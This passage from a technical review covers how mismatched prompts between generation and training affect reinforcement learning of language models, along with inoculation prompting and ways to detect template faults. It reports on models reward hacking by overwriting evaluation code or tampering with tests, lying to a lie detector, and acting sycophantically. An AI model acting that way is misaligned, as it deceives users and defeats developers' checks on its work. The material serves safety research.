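The abstract also describes a task in which models could overwrite the function that evaluated their code, and recontextualization prevented them from learning to do so.

The chat experiment is the best evidence that the difference between prompts matters. Using the same prompt for generation and training increased gaming whether the prompt was neutral, encouraged gaming or discouraged it. Gaming fell only when the training prompt was more permissive than the generation prompt. A vague request to overfit to the evaluation criteria reduced gaming more than a description of the exact trick did, so developers may not have to predict every flaw in a reward.

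The deception result is much harder to interpret. The researchers later found that GRPO's ratio, which compared probabilities under the two prompts, often fell outside the clipping range, so many responses contributed nothing to the update. Ordinary training with similarly skewed ratios worked about as well, and so did training with random replacement prompts. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from the model learning less. The deception task was also the only early task to use GRPO. The other three used fine-tuning on high-scoring responses, so they provide less direct evidence about policy-gradient training.

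Recontextualization modestly impairs learning. In the sycophancy experiment, accuracy on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, was 60.1% before training, 57.6% after ordinary training and about 55.5% after each recontextualized version. On AlpacaEval, which measures general answer quality, ordinary training raised the score from 23.3 to 31.8, while the recontextualized versions scored between 29.3 and 31.9. The method is also less useful when the reward is good. With a lie detector that caught 95% of lies instead of 70%, ordinary training ended with 4.4% deception and a true reward of 1.90, compared with 6.0% and 1.71 for recontextualization.

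### How behaviour becomes attached to a prompt

The proposed explanation is that training associates a behaviour with the prompt used to compute the loss, even if a different prompt produced the behaviour. In the perfect-labels experiment, the system prompt caused the model to reason about tests, and training associated that reasoning with a neutral prompt. Recontextualization reinforces hacks only after a prompt that permits them, so hacks should become less common under other prompts. When the model behaves well, training associates the good behaviour with the permissive prompt, which teaches the model not to hack even when the prompt permits it.

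This explanation may not hold, because the permissive prompt plays no part in producing a hack if the model was generating under a prompt that forbids hacking. The gradient may therefore not link hacking to the permissive prompt, and could instead make hacking more likely under every prompt. A related method, *inoculation prompting*, requests the bad behaviour during training and removes the request at deployment. In reinforcement learning, this method uses the same permissive prompt for generation and training, so the prompt probably caused the hacks, and training can strengthen that link. Inoculation on a fixed dataset, however, also trains on responses that the permissive prompt did not produce.

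Two 2025 papers with the main title *Inoculation Prompting* disagree less than they may seem to about how much the prompt's meaning matters. Tan and colleagues found that only prompts mentioning the behaviour worked, while an irrelevant prompt and a placebo worded much like a successful prompt did not. Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each prompt elicited the behaviour before training and how well the prompt protected against that behaviour. The correlation between the two ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 across their settings. Some strongly eliciting prompts still protected poorly, so elicitation can't be all that matters.

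Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found a second mechanism, which can work even when the prompt's meaning is irrelevant to the trait. A model can learn to show a trait mainly when some fixed feature of the training prompt is present, which they call *conditionalization*. They replicated seven inoculation experiments, adding irrelevant sentences, such as a fact about Venus, to the training prompts. Training with these sentences partly or fully suppressed some learned traits when the test prompt omitted them, but it had the opposite effect in an experiment on Spanish and capital letters. Riché and Warncke used one random seed per result, so the effect sizes are uncertain. The recontextualization researchers responded that irrelevant prompts gave similar results in a couple of their own settings, although such prompts had failed in the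 chat experiment.

These mechanisms should have different side effects. If the prompt works through its meaning, training should suppress the requested misbehaviour and leave useful skills alone. Conditionalization ties everything the model learned to the training prompt, including the skills. Riché and Warncke found that a fixed inoculation prompt often suppressed the desired trait too. Using thousands of rephrasings usually restored that trait, but often restored the unwanted one as well.

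### Replications and failures in 2026

Later tests mostly concern inoculation prompting. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models almost always exploited a loophole when the training prompt mentioned it, and almost never did once the prompt left it out. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work in which inoculation prompting only partly protected against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. It also reports that Anthropic used inoculation prompting to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

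Inoculation prompting did worse on sycophancy. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tested models on users' false claims about greatest common divisors, where a model must give the right answer as well as agree less. Inoculation rarely led models to correct the claims. This doesn't contradict the sycophancy result for recontextualization, which measured flattery and general quality instead.

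*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) used the same system prompt throughout training. After GRPO training on programming problems, Qwen3-4B hacked in 49.8% of responses under that prompt. The proposed remedy keeps responses under a default prompt close to the original model's, and it reduced hacking even under the training prompt. Constraining behaviour under one prompt can therefore change it under another, which is hard to explain if models learn behaviour separately for each prompt.

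### From deliberate to accidental changes

The accidental error closest to these experiments is a system prompt that reaches the engine but not the trainer, which amounts to unintended context distillation. Whether it does harm depends on the prompt's content. If the missing prompt told an agent to run commands without asking for confirmation, training on successful rollouts could make the agent skip confirmation by default. If it warned against sycophancy, the bug might improve the model, because generating under such a warning and training under a neutral prompt reduced sycophancy in the recontextualization experiments.

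The perfect-labels result probably overstates how strongly a dropped prompt would affect GRPO. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates every response in the dataset. GRPO's advantages average to zero within each group, so a habit that is equally common in high-scoring and low-scoring responses is neither reinforced nor discouraged on average. Reasoning about tests would become more common only if rollouts containing it tended to score higher, which is quite plausible in coding tasks with hackable tests.

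The mismatch's effect also depends on whether the denominator of GRPO's ratio comes from the trainer or the engine. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.5 with the system prompt and 0.05 without it. If the trainer recomputes the old probability without the prompt, the ratio on a fresh batch is 1 and the token gets its full weight. If the denominator comes from the engine, which had the prompt, the ratio is 0.1. A positive advantage then has a tenth of its usual effect, and with a negative advantage, clipping removes the token's gradient. Importance weights would similarly shrink the token's influence, but they wouldn't fix the bug, because the model would still learn to act without a system prompt that it may well have in deployment.

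A production case shows that habits can also spread from one prompt to another when the pipeline is working correctly. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a rise in goblin metaphors to a reward meant for a "Nerdy" personality, which had its own system prompt. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate in other responses. The reward applied only with the Nerdy prompt, but during training, goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without that prompt.

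OpenAI also found many examples with goblins in the data for fine-tuning a later model, and suggests that reusing the model's own outputs strengthened the habit. If developers stored those outputs without the Nerdy prompt, this was context distillation, but OpenAI does not say whether they did. The case makes it more plausible that dropping a prompt by mistake can have harmful effects. It also means that finding a habit outside its original context is not evidence of a dropped prompt, because ordinary generalization can produce the same result.

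Pruned reasoning usually creates the reverse mismatch, where the training prompt contains text that the generation prompt lacked. In the earlier hypothetical example, the harness had deleted a plan to call three tools, and the model stopped after two. If that rollout succeeds and the trainer restores the plan, the update reinforces stopping early despite the plan. Many such updates might teach the model to follow its own reasoning less closely. The closest evidence is the small loss of instruction-following under recontextualization, which also trains on responses that do not fit the prompt. At the start of the deception experiment, for example, every training prompt included an instruction to lie, but only a quarter of the responses contained a lie.

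If the engine had the full history but the trainer has only a summary of it, a rollout may correctly name a file that the summary omits. Reinforcing that response rewards the model for stating a detail missing from its context, which could encourage guessing. If the engine had only the summary and the trainer restores the full history, the model may learn to ignore details it could have used. No experiment described here tested either case. The effects are harder to predict than those of a dropped system prompt, because summaries differ between rollouts and their effects may partly cancel out.

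*Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) describes a mismatch that the developers noticed before training on it. Their model could look up safety rules. When it requested them, the agent software deleted the stop token after the request and pasted the rules into the same assistant message. Training on the joined text would have left out the model's decision to stop and wait for the rules. The developers instead split each rollout into two samples and trained only on the model's latest output in each. They did not measure how training on the joined text would have affected the model's behaviour.

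### Spaces and token boundaries

None of these experiments changed only the whitespace or token boundaries between generation and training. Context distillation gives some reason to expect a smaller effect from such a change. If extra spaces in an old tool call barely change what the model writes next, training on those responses with the other prompt should teach it little, except perhaps a preference for the spacing itself. A small change in probabilities could still cause objective-level hacking, but through a separate mechanism.

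Conditionalization is a reason not to dismiss small changes entirely. Riché and Warncke report that even the tokens marking the start and end of a system prompt can become tied to a learned trait. They saw this when the training examples all had system prompts, which varied, and the test had none. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) trained a special token to mark unsafe behaviour, and found that the behaviour often appeared even when the prompt negated the instruction containing the token. But in both cases the marker was a consistent feature of the training data, and the important change came at test time. If a stray space appears in the engine's context but not the trainer's, the model can't learn it as a marker in this way, unless the space also separates training from deployment.

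The effect of editing a prompt can also depend more on whether the meaning changes than on how many characters change. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned models on data that can lead them to identify as Hitler, using an inoculation prompt that asked for the answer of a well-known 20th-century person. The models identified as Hitler 90% of the time with that prompt, and slight paraphrases also produced high rates. Deleting either "well-known" or "20th-century" reduced the rate to zero.

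How much the edit changes the model's internal state may be a better guide. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared prompts by the model's internal activations just before it responded. Across two behaviours and two sizes of Qwen2.5, similarity in these activations predicted which prompts would bring back a suppressed behaviour better than similarity in wording or text embeddings did. The result is a correlation and concerns prompts at test time, but developers could use the same measurement to check whether the spaced and compact versions of a tool call put the model in nearly the same state before testing the difference with a full training run.

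## How mismatches can hide learned behaviour, and how they are detected

A mismatch can keep developers from noticing what a model has learned. They may test the model with a different chat template from the one used in training, mistake a software fault for learned behaviour (or the reverse), or trust averages that stay normal while the model gets worse.

### Testing under a different template

Passing sampled token IDs through unchanged keeps mismatches from distorting the gradient, but it can make the token sequences in training differ from those in production, where a chat template usually renders the whole conversation from messages. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two models for agentic coding, warns that a missing newline or trailing space can significantly degrade a model after deployment, though it gives no measurements.

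Poolside checks for such differences throughout training. Its production template has an option that copies the model's raw output into the assistant messages. After every generation step, the training software renders the conversation with this option on and requires the result to exactly match the decoded text of the stored rollout. An extra newline around a tool result would make the check fail at the step where the newline first appeared.

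Poolside's claim that this eliminates the risk of a mismatch at deployment seems too strong. The check compares strings, so it can't detect when two different lists of token IDs decode to the same text. It also doesn't cover how the template writes a parsed tool call when the option is off. If a customer's application sends back parsed messages, an old call could still gain spaces that it never had in training. (Miles's comparator does render assistant messages from scratch, but only logs the differences.) Poolside reduces the remaining risk by running training rollouts in the same agent harness its customers use, with the same tools and template.

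Changing the template can hide a behaviour as well as lower a score. The Laguna models are trained with all their earlier reasoning in context, so testers who use a template that deletes old reasoning could miss a behaviour that depends on that reasoning. In the recontextualization experiments, the choice of training prompt affected how the models later behaved under other prompts, which gives some reason to take this risk seriously. Safety behaviour can also depend on how the same text is tokenized.

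### How much of the early gains came from the prompt format

Templates can distort measurements even when training and testing use the same one. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two base models on five mathematics benchmarks with several prompt formats. One was the R1 template, which contains an instruction to put the reasoning and the answer in separate tags. The table gives average accuracy before reinforcement learning.

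| Prompt format | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone, no template | 33.1% | 38.2% |
| Qwen's mathematics template | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| Four worked examples | 19.7% | 23.8% |
| R1 template | 7.9% | 0.0% |

They then trained the smaller model with no template and with each of the two templates. Given a suitable set of questions, every version reached about 40%. Using the R1 template throughout gives a gain of about 32 points, while using no template gives about 7. The 25-point difference is ability that the R1 template had suppressed and training restored.

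With the R1 template, this restoration needed broad data, and narrow question sets led to a lower final score. With Qwen's own template, training on the grade-school problems of GSM8K gave the best result of all. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers pretrained these models on questions joined directly to their answers, which would explain why a bare question works best. Other model families may differ. The Llama and DeepSeek models in the study answered questions more reliably with the R1 template.

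Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found a similar problem in seven widely read papers on reinforcement learning. Most of the papers reported a score for the untrained model well below its official score, and in several, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did under a proper evaluation.

A model can also gain points by moving its answer to where the grading program looks for it. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) scored the same outputs in two ways for four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, each a base model and its publicly released successor trained on mathematics. On three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics, the successors gained an average of 22.5 points when programs copied from public code extracted the answers, but only 4.0 points when the program accepted an answer either in a box or in the surrounding text. The change of format therefore accounted for about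 82% of the apparent gain. The estimate was 77% when language models read a sample of the responses instead.

The 82% figure depends heavily on the grading program and the model. With a public program that also searches the text for letters, 56% of the gain was due to format. For a 32-billion-parameter pair, the share was only 2%, because the base model already boxed its answers when prompted to. Lyu did not reproduce any published evaluation, so the 82% is not an estimate of the error in published results.

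Training can improve both the format and the answers. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) scored Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with and without requiring the answer to appear in a set wrapper. Short training raised the share of responses with the wrapper from 9% to 53% and strict accuracy from 5.0% to 17.5%, while accuracy regardless of format changed much less. After 2,000 further steps, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) also finds that rewarding correct answers can bring a further improvement over rewarding any readable answer. Recovery from poor formatting therefore explains much of the gain in some early results, but Lyu also cites two 2026 studies that controlled the prompt format and still found part of the gain.

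### Changing one thing at a time

While connecting its models to open-source software, Poolside found a parsing fault that made the model appear to misuse its special tokens. The parsers treated each streamed piece of output as a single token. When a piece contained several, the parser silently dropped any text after a marker such as the end of the reasoning block. Another parser searched the entire prompt for the end-of-reasoning marker, so it could find one from an earlier turn and treat the current reasoning as finished.

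A developer who blamed the model for either fault might have trained it to correct a mistake it hadn't made. Developers can also miss mistakes the model did make, because a parser that repairs invalid JSON makes a model look more reliable than it is.

To locate a fault, a developer can freeze one checkpoint and take a few hundred recorded rollouts. For each sampled response, the procedure computes the probability of the same tokens under conditions that differ in one respect:

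1. The engine scores the response after the exact token IDs that it originally received. Any difference from the recorded probabilities is either ordinary numerical variation or a reporting error.
2. The engine scores the response after a history with the same text but re-encoded token IDs.
3. The engine scores the response after a history that the chat template has rendered again from parsed messages.
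4. The trainer scores the response after the history from step 3. For a mixture-of-experts model, a second pass with the engine's choice of experts separates routing from other numerical differences.

Let $y$ be the response and $c_0$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ the histories in steps 1, 2 and 3. The total gap then splits exactly:

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{infer}}(y\mid c_0)}{\pi_{\mathrm{train}}(y\mid c_2)}=\underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{infer}}(y\mid c_0)}{\pi_{\mathrm{infer}}(y\mid c_1)}}_{\text{token IDs}}+\underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{infer}}(y\mid c_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{infer}}(y\mid c_2)}}_{\text{template}}+\underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{infer}}(y\mid c_2)}{\pi_{\mathrm{train}}(y\mid c_2)}}_{\text{engine}}.$$

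Suppose the four log-probabilities are −2.0, −2.1, −5.0 and −5.1. The template accounts for 2.9 of the total gap of 3.1 and makes the response about 18 times less likely, so better kernels would hardly help. The parts always add up to the total, but their sizes can depend on the order of the changes, so it's worth repeating a close result in a different order. Yang and colleagues split the gap for their terminal agent in much the same way, into policy lag, token drift, choice of experts and remaining numerical differences.

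Holding the weights fixed requires checking that every engine has the intended version. *Miles v0.1* points out that if one engine in a group still has older weights, an evaluation can silently mix two versions of the model. Miles therefore compares the average weight version across all samples with the intended version, and confirms that no request used a mixture of versions.

To measure how often a behaviour occurs, the developer has to generate new responses under each condition and read the raw output as well as the parsed version, because probabilities alone don't show the rate. For an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 5% from one of 10% at the usual significance level, the developer needs about 430 rollouts per condition.

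A model may learn to show a behaviour only under the training template, so a behaviour that disappears under another template isn't necessarily a software fault. Running the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning under both templates helps to distinguish learned behaviour from a fault. If only the later checkpoint shows the behaviour, and the raw output confirms it, training has changed the model. If both checkpoints show it equally under one template, the template is the more likely cause.

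### A worked case: reward falls after a change to tool use

Suppose a team moves test files out of its coding agent's reach and, in the same update, starts rendering old tool calls from parsed messages. The mean reward then falls from 0.60 to 0.40. The update may have closed a loophole that let the agent earn reward by tampering with the tests, or the new rendering may have altered the history the agent works from. Exploitation usually raises the measured reward, so a sudden fall fits a closed loophole better than a new exploit.

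The team can take the checkpoint from just before the update and run it, without further training, on the same tasks under all four combinations of the two changes. The table gives invented results that would point to each explanation.

| Test files | History | Reward if the agent relied on the test files | Reward if the altered history is to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within reach | Original | 0.60 | 0.60 |
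| Within reach | Re-rendered | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Out of reach | Original | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Out of reach | Re-rendered | 0.40 | 0.40 |

An agent that relies on the test files may be reading them for legitimate reasons rather than exploiting them. The team should therefore run a clean copy of the tests on the finished work, outside the agent's environment. If the clean tests give about 0.40 even when the agent could reach the files, about a third of the original reward was false. If they give 0.60, the agent had used the files legitimately and lost useful information when it couldn't reach them. Without such a check, tampering can be hard to detect. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests run inside the agent's environment with no tamper detection, and suggest read-only files and checksums.

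If the frozen checkpoint scores about 0.60 in all four conditions, the damage came from training after the update, and the team should compare the exact contexts that the engine and the trainer used. Restarting from the same checkpoint with matching contexts would then test whether the context mismatch caused the decline.

Longer rollouts would not settle the question, because Yang and colleagues saw them from both causes. In experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model, rewarding the agent for each test passed gave it an incentive to keep going, and the number of turns grew. In another campaign, the failed summaries described earlier made agents repeat finished work. Yang and colleagues call turn growth "an ambiguous diagnostic" and note that a length penalty would not fix the memory failure. They recommend checking what the agent remembers after each summary and whether it repeats work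 whose results it has lost.

Counting repeated commands may not help either. In one test case, an agent kept trying a dead download site until error pages filled its context, and it lost 50 of its 100 turns. It repeated 6.5% of its commands, while the agent that solved the task repeated 7.0%.

### What the monitoring measures miss

For each sampled token, let $g_t=\log p_t-\log q_t$ be the gap between the trainer's and the engine's log-probabilities at the same weights. Each of the following measures can look normal during a serious failure.

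| Measure | Definition | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gap | Average of $\lvert g_t\rvert$ over all trained tokens | Large gaps at a few tokens |
| Largest gap | Maximum of $\lvert g_t\rvert$ | Small one-sided gaps that add up over a response |
| Correlation between engines | Correlation of $\log p_t$ with $\log q_t$ over sampled tokens | Constant shifts and changes of scale |
| Share of clipped tokens | Fraction of tokens that the clip removes from the gradient | Gaps inside the limits, and how far the others exceed them |
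| Exact-prefix failures | Fraction of turns after which the next prompt does not begin with the earlier tokens | All numerical differences, and formatting errors that both programs share |

The mean gap is least sensitive at the positions where a template fault is most likely to appear. Suppose a rollout has 10,000 sampled tokens and 30 tool calls, and the gap is 1.0 at the first token of each call but 0.005 everywhere else. The mean rises only from 0.005 to 0.008, whereas a separate average over the first token of each call would be 1.0.

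Yang and colleagues found that mistakenly dividing by the number of small batches instead of the number of trained tokens could inflate the mean gap a thousandfold. They also observed that a slow rise in the combined gap may only reflect larger policy updates, which is a reason to log policy lag separately.

The maximum difference between training and generation can miss a large gap at a single token if it is calculated from response averages. *Training-Inference-Mismatch*, part of the documentation for the training framework Swift, describes a maximum and minimum of this kind for the difference in log-perplexity, which is averaged over each response. Swift can log these figures and the effective sample size without changing the loss, so developers can compare several measures before choosing a correction.

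The correlation between the engine's and the trainer's log-probabilities is especially easy to misread. It would be 1 even if the trainer gave every sampled token exactly half the engine's probability. Small random errors barely lower it. If the engine's log-probabilities have a standard deviation of 1, and the trainer's differ from them by independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the correlation is still 0.995.

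The share of clipped tokens depends on the denominator of the probability ratio. When the trainer recomputes that denominator, the share is zero on every fresh batch, so a low share, like a flat KL estimate, gives little reassurance. Swift has a measure with a similar name, but it counts the samples that an importance-weighting rule has truncated or masked.

Counting exact-prefix failures is the most direct test for a changed conversation, but it also counts deliberate summaries as failures and misses a wrong template that the engine and trainer both use. The count has to compare the engine's actual prompts, not the assembled training sequence.

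None of these measures covers rollouts that never reach the trainer. In one training step, Yang and colleagues' scheduler cancelled 48 of 561 rollouts because enough others had finished first, although the batch looked complete. Slow rollouts tend to come from harder tasks, so a failure concentrated in those tasks could have little effect on the averages. Mean reward can also hide changes. In the same project, it stayed between 0.34 and 0.36 for about 60 steps while the score on held-out tasks kept improving. A flat average could also hide a decline on some tasks.

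By re-scoring a fixed set of rollouts at every checkpoint, developers would be able to tell whether the mismatch has grown or the model has started to write less predictable text. The fixed set gradually stops resembling the model's current responses, so developers also need to measure the mismatch on fresh rollouts.

### Whether a mismatch has hidden unsafe behaviour

None of the studies or incidents described so far shows an accidental token-level mismatch producing or concealing deception, reward exploitation or another safety-relevant behaviour. The closest cases are much milder: Poolside's parser fault looked like a formatting error, and the failed summaries in Yang and colleagues' project made agents waste turns. Neither is evidence of a change in a model's values or goals.

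Experiments have shown that mismatches can lower rewards, destabilise gradients and cause collapse. An accidental mismatch might also give a model different goals, or hide goals it already has, but this is still conjecture. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence against it, because most of the mismatch experiments did not look for such changes. A more direct test would train one model with matched generation and training programs and another with mismatched ones, then give both the same safety evaluations under the training template and the production template.
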